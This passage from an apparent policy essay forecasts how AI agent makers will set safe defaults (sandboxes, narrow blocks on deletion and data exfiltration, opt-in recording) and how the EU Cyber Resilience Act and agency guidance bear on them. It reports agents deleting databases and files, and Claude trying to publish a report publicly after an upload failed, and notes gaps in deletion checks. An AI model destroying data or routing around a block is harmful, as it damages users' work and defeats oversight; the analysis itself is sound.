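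OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Cowork already work this way by default. Claude Code is the main exception, because Anthropic thinks a sandbox takes too much upkeep. That objection is getting weaker. Claude can now list the internet addresses a sandboxed command needs, and auto mode's check reviews the list along with the command. If the check approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command only (Anthropic). A developer's agent can then download a software package without a permission prompt or general internet access.

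The analogy is weakest for agents that work across many accounts. A web page seldom needs anything outside its own site, so the same-origin policy broke little. A personal assistant is useful because it can read an email, check a calendar and pay a bill, and any limit tight enough to make it safe would prevent much of this. The gym assistant caused damage in the booking system it was supposed to use, so a sandbox around the user's computer would not have helped.

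Browser makers took about 25 years to build containment, from the same-origin policy to site isolation. Agent makers are moving faster, partly because they can reuse sandboxes that operating systems already provide. Programming agents seem likely to be contained by default by the end of 2028, while general assistants are less likely to be.

### Narrow blocks, as with macros and AutoRun

Microsoft restricted macros and AutoRun after years of visible abuse, and both restrictions spared most legitimate uses. For agents, the visible harm has come mostly from deletion. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an accident blamed on Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent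 reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. These reports may omit what the user had allowed, but they describe the kind of event that precedes a change of default.

Anthropic has already introduced some narrow restrictions. Auto mode always blocks certain ways of sending code or secrets out, even if the user agrees. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves (Anthropic). This is the same kind of block as Office's macro block. Deleting a home directory only brings up a permission prompt, which users in bypass mode can now turn off through an option whose name contains "even more dangerously".

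A narrow block needs something the software can check easily, like the Mark of the Web or the type of drive. For agents, payments and outgoing data are good candidates for narrow blocks because they pass through a payment service or a network connection. Deletion is harder to recognise. Claude Code's check for dangerous deletions covers two common commands, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some deletions and that other approved commands can delete the same files. Programmers also delete files routinely, so a broad block would disrupt much of their normal work. Makers may find it easier to make deletion reversible, for example with automatic backups, or to keep agents away from live databases, as Replit did after its accident in 2025.

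Criminals took weeks or months to replace macros, but an agent may try another route within seconds of being blocked, with no bad intent. Inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed, and auto mode's check stopped it. Blocking one command or address will therefore protect less than blocking a result, such as confidential data leaving the company by any route. However, judging the result usually takes a model, which can be wrong, whereas a rule about one command always gives the same answer.

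It is still uncertain how much these blocks disrupt legitimate work. At Gusto, a software company, auto mode's check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks, but it does not report how many of the blocks were mistaken. If many were, agent makers would face the same pressure that made Microsoft withdraw its macro block in July 2022.

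Narrow blocks are still the most likely of the three outcomes. Makers have begun to add them, the blocks leave the product usable, and each publicised accident gives makers a specific action to restrict.

### Opt-in recording, as with Recall and telemetry

Agents increasingly keep records of what people do, as ChatGPT does on Macs with Computer History. These features are easy to separate from the rest of an agent. Codex, for example, can still write code if ChatGPT has no record of the user's screen. Makers can therefore leave record-keeping off by default without losing the product, which they can't do with an agent's ability to act.

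Whether these features start on or off by default will probably depend on when they draw criticism, as it did for Recall and Windows telemetry. If that pattern holds, a recording feature criticized before its release will quickly become opt-in, while one that reaches millions of people quietly will stay on until a regulator acts.

The forecast is weaker for data that an agent needs to work. When an agent fixes a program, the model usually runs on the maker's servers, so the relevant code has to go there. Asking users to opt in to sending it would amount to asking them to opt in to the whole agent. Disputes are more likely to be about what the maker does afterwards, such as how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. Data protection law limits companies to the data their purpose requires, but an assistant meant to help with everything has a very broad purpose.

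### The Cyber Resilience Act and official guidance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, requires makers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A maker and a business customer can agree on different settings only if the product is tailor-made. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

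Since 11 September 2026 the Act has required makers to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Its rule on default settings applies from 11 December 2027, and covers products sold before then only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. Agents change every few weeks, so whether the rule covers those already sold will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new model as a substantial modification.

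Many agents appear to be covered. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance includes standalone software such as apps, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes, and the Act's definition extends to remote data processing that belongs to a product. It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that people use only through a website. The EU has also tied the cybersecurity requirement in its AI Act to the newer law since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

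The Act does not define a secure default for an agent. Its requirements apply based on the maker's risk assessment. Anthropic could argue from its experiment that auto mode is safer than asking the user, while a critic could cite Codex to argue that a secure default includes a sandbox. The Act also requires products to protect data against changes "not authorised by the user", which might cover an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete.

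Technical standards should settle some of this, but they are unfinished. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline lists further standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main rules apply. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission proposed moving the 2026 deadlines back by two months.

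A fine over an agent's default is unlikely before 2029. The rule on defaults will have applied for just over a year by the end of 2028, and Microsoft took nearly three years after releasing Windows 10 to change its European setup, even under pressure from regulators. The law may have more effect before any fine, if makers tighten their defaults in late 2027 to avoid a dispute. They might do so only in Europe, as Microsoft at first did with telemetry. The Act could also push a default towards "on", since it requires automatic security updates, where applicable, to be on by default with an easy way to opt out.

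Official guidance on agents is not backed by fines. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that agents, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. It also recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, connections to outside networks and the deletion of critical records. These categories are much the same as those in the narrow-block forecast.

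Claude Code's default only partly fits this advice. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask, while the agencies want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. But the agencies also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy, which is close to what auto mode does. They warn against permissions checked only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old approval. Auto mode reviews most risky actions individually, so it handles this better than the "don't ask again" button it partly replaces.

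Governments disagree on how closely people should supervise AI agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement for AI agents used in government, in which the system runs by itself while people observe and step in when needed. That could permit auto mode in official use, and makes it less likely that guidance alone will bring back approval of every step.

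### What to look for by the end of 2028

The table lists the evidence that would support or count against each forecast. The five programming agents in the first row are Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI.

| Forecast | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter containment | At least four of the five agents start with limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces | Claude Code still starts without a sandbox and the others have copied it, or Codex has dropped its sandbox by default |
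| Narrow blocks | After publicised accidents, at least two makers add a default block on some deletions, payments or outgoing data, and leave other actions on | Serious accidents continue, but makers add only better models and warnings, or they remove existing blocks |
| Opt-in recording | A major maker makes a recording feature opt-in after criticism or a regulator's decision | A major maker keeps continuous recording on by default worldwide for a year, despite criticism |

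Only new blocks count toward the narrow-block forecast, because some existed before 2027. Permission prompts don't count, since a user can approve them with one click. A recording feature that starts as opt-in without outside pressure would match the predicted outcome but provide little evidence about its cause.

If better models make serious accidents rare, makers may see no need to add more blocks. That would make the forecast useless in practice, though it would not refute the link between visible harm and blocks. If a maker turned off its agent's ability to act for all users for more than a few weeks, that would count against the whole approach.

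### The case against forecasting from so few examples

A forecast from five features rests on very little evidence. The best-supported condition is that makers turn off a feature people already use only when they can preserve most legitimate uses or offer a replacement. Macros, AutoRun, Flash and the Windows XP firewall all fit it. But if these cases were independent and the condition held only 47% of the time, all four would still fit about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, four matching cases therefore cannot rule out that the condition fails more often than it holds.

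The evidence is weaker than four cases would suggest, because three of them come from Microsoft and the containment forecast rests on JavaScript alone. Anyone who looks for conditions after seeing the outcomes will also find some that fit, and agents differ from the earlier features in important ways.

The forecasts rest on incentives as well as on counting cases. Companies avoid switching off what their customers pay for, respond to harm that others can see, and prefer remedies that break little. These incentives would be plausible without the five histories, which mainly show what happens when they conflict. Claude Code also adds a new case that partly fits the pattern. The claim that makers loosen safe defaults that interrupt work was based only on Office, but Anthropic later cited interruptions as a reason for moving Claude Code to auto mode. The fit is imperfect because Anthropic also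 argues that auto mode is safer.

The reply does not make predictions about dates more reliable. Microsoft waited six years to make its macro policy the default, whereas Anthropic reversed one of its defaults within 17 days. Even if incentives favour narrow blocks, one could reasonably doubt that those blocks will arrive by 2028.
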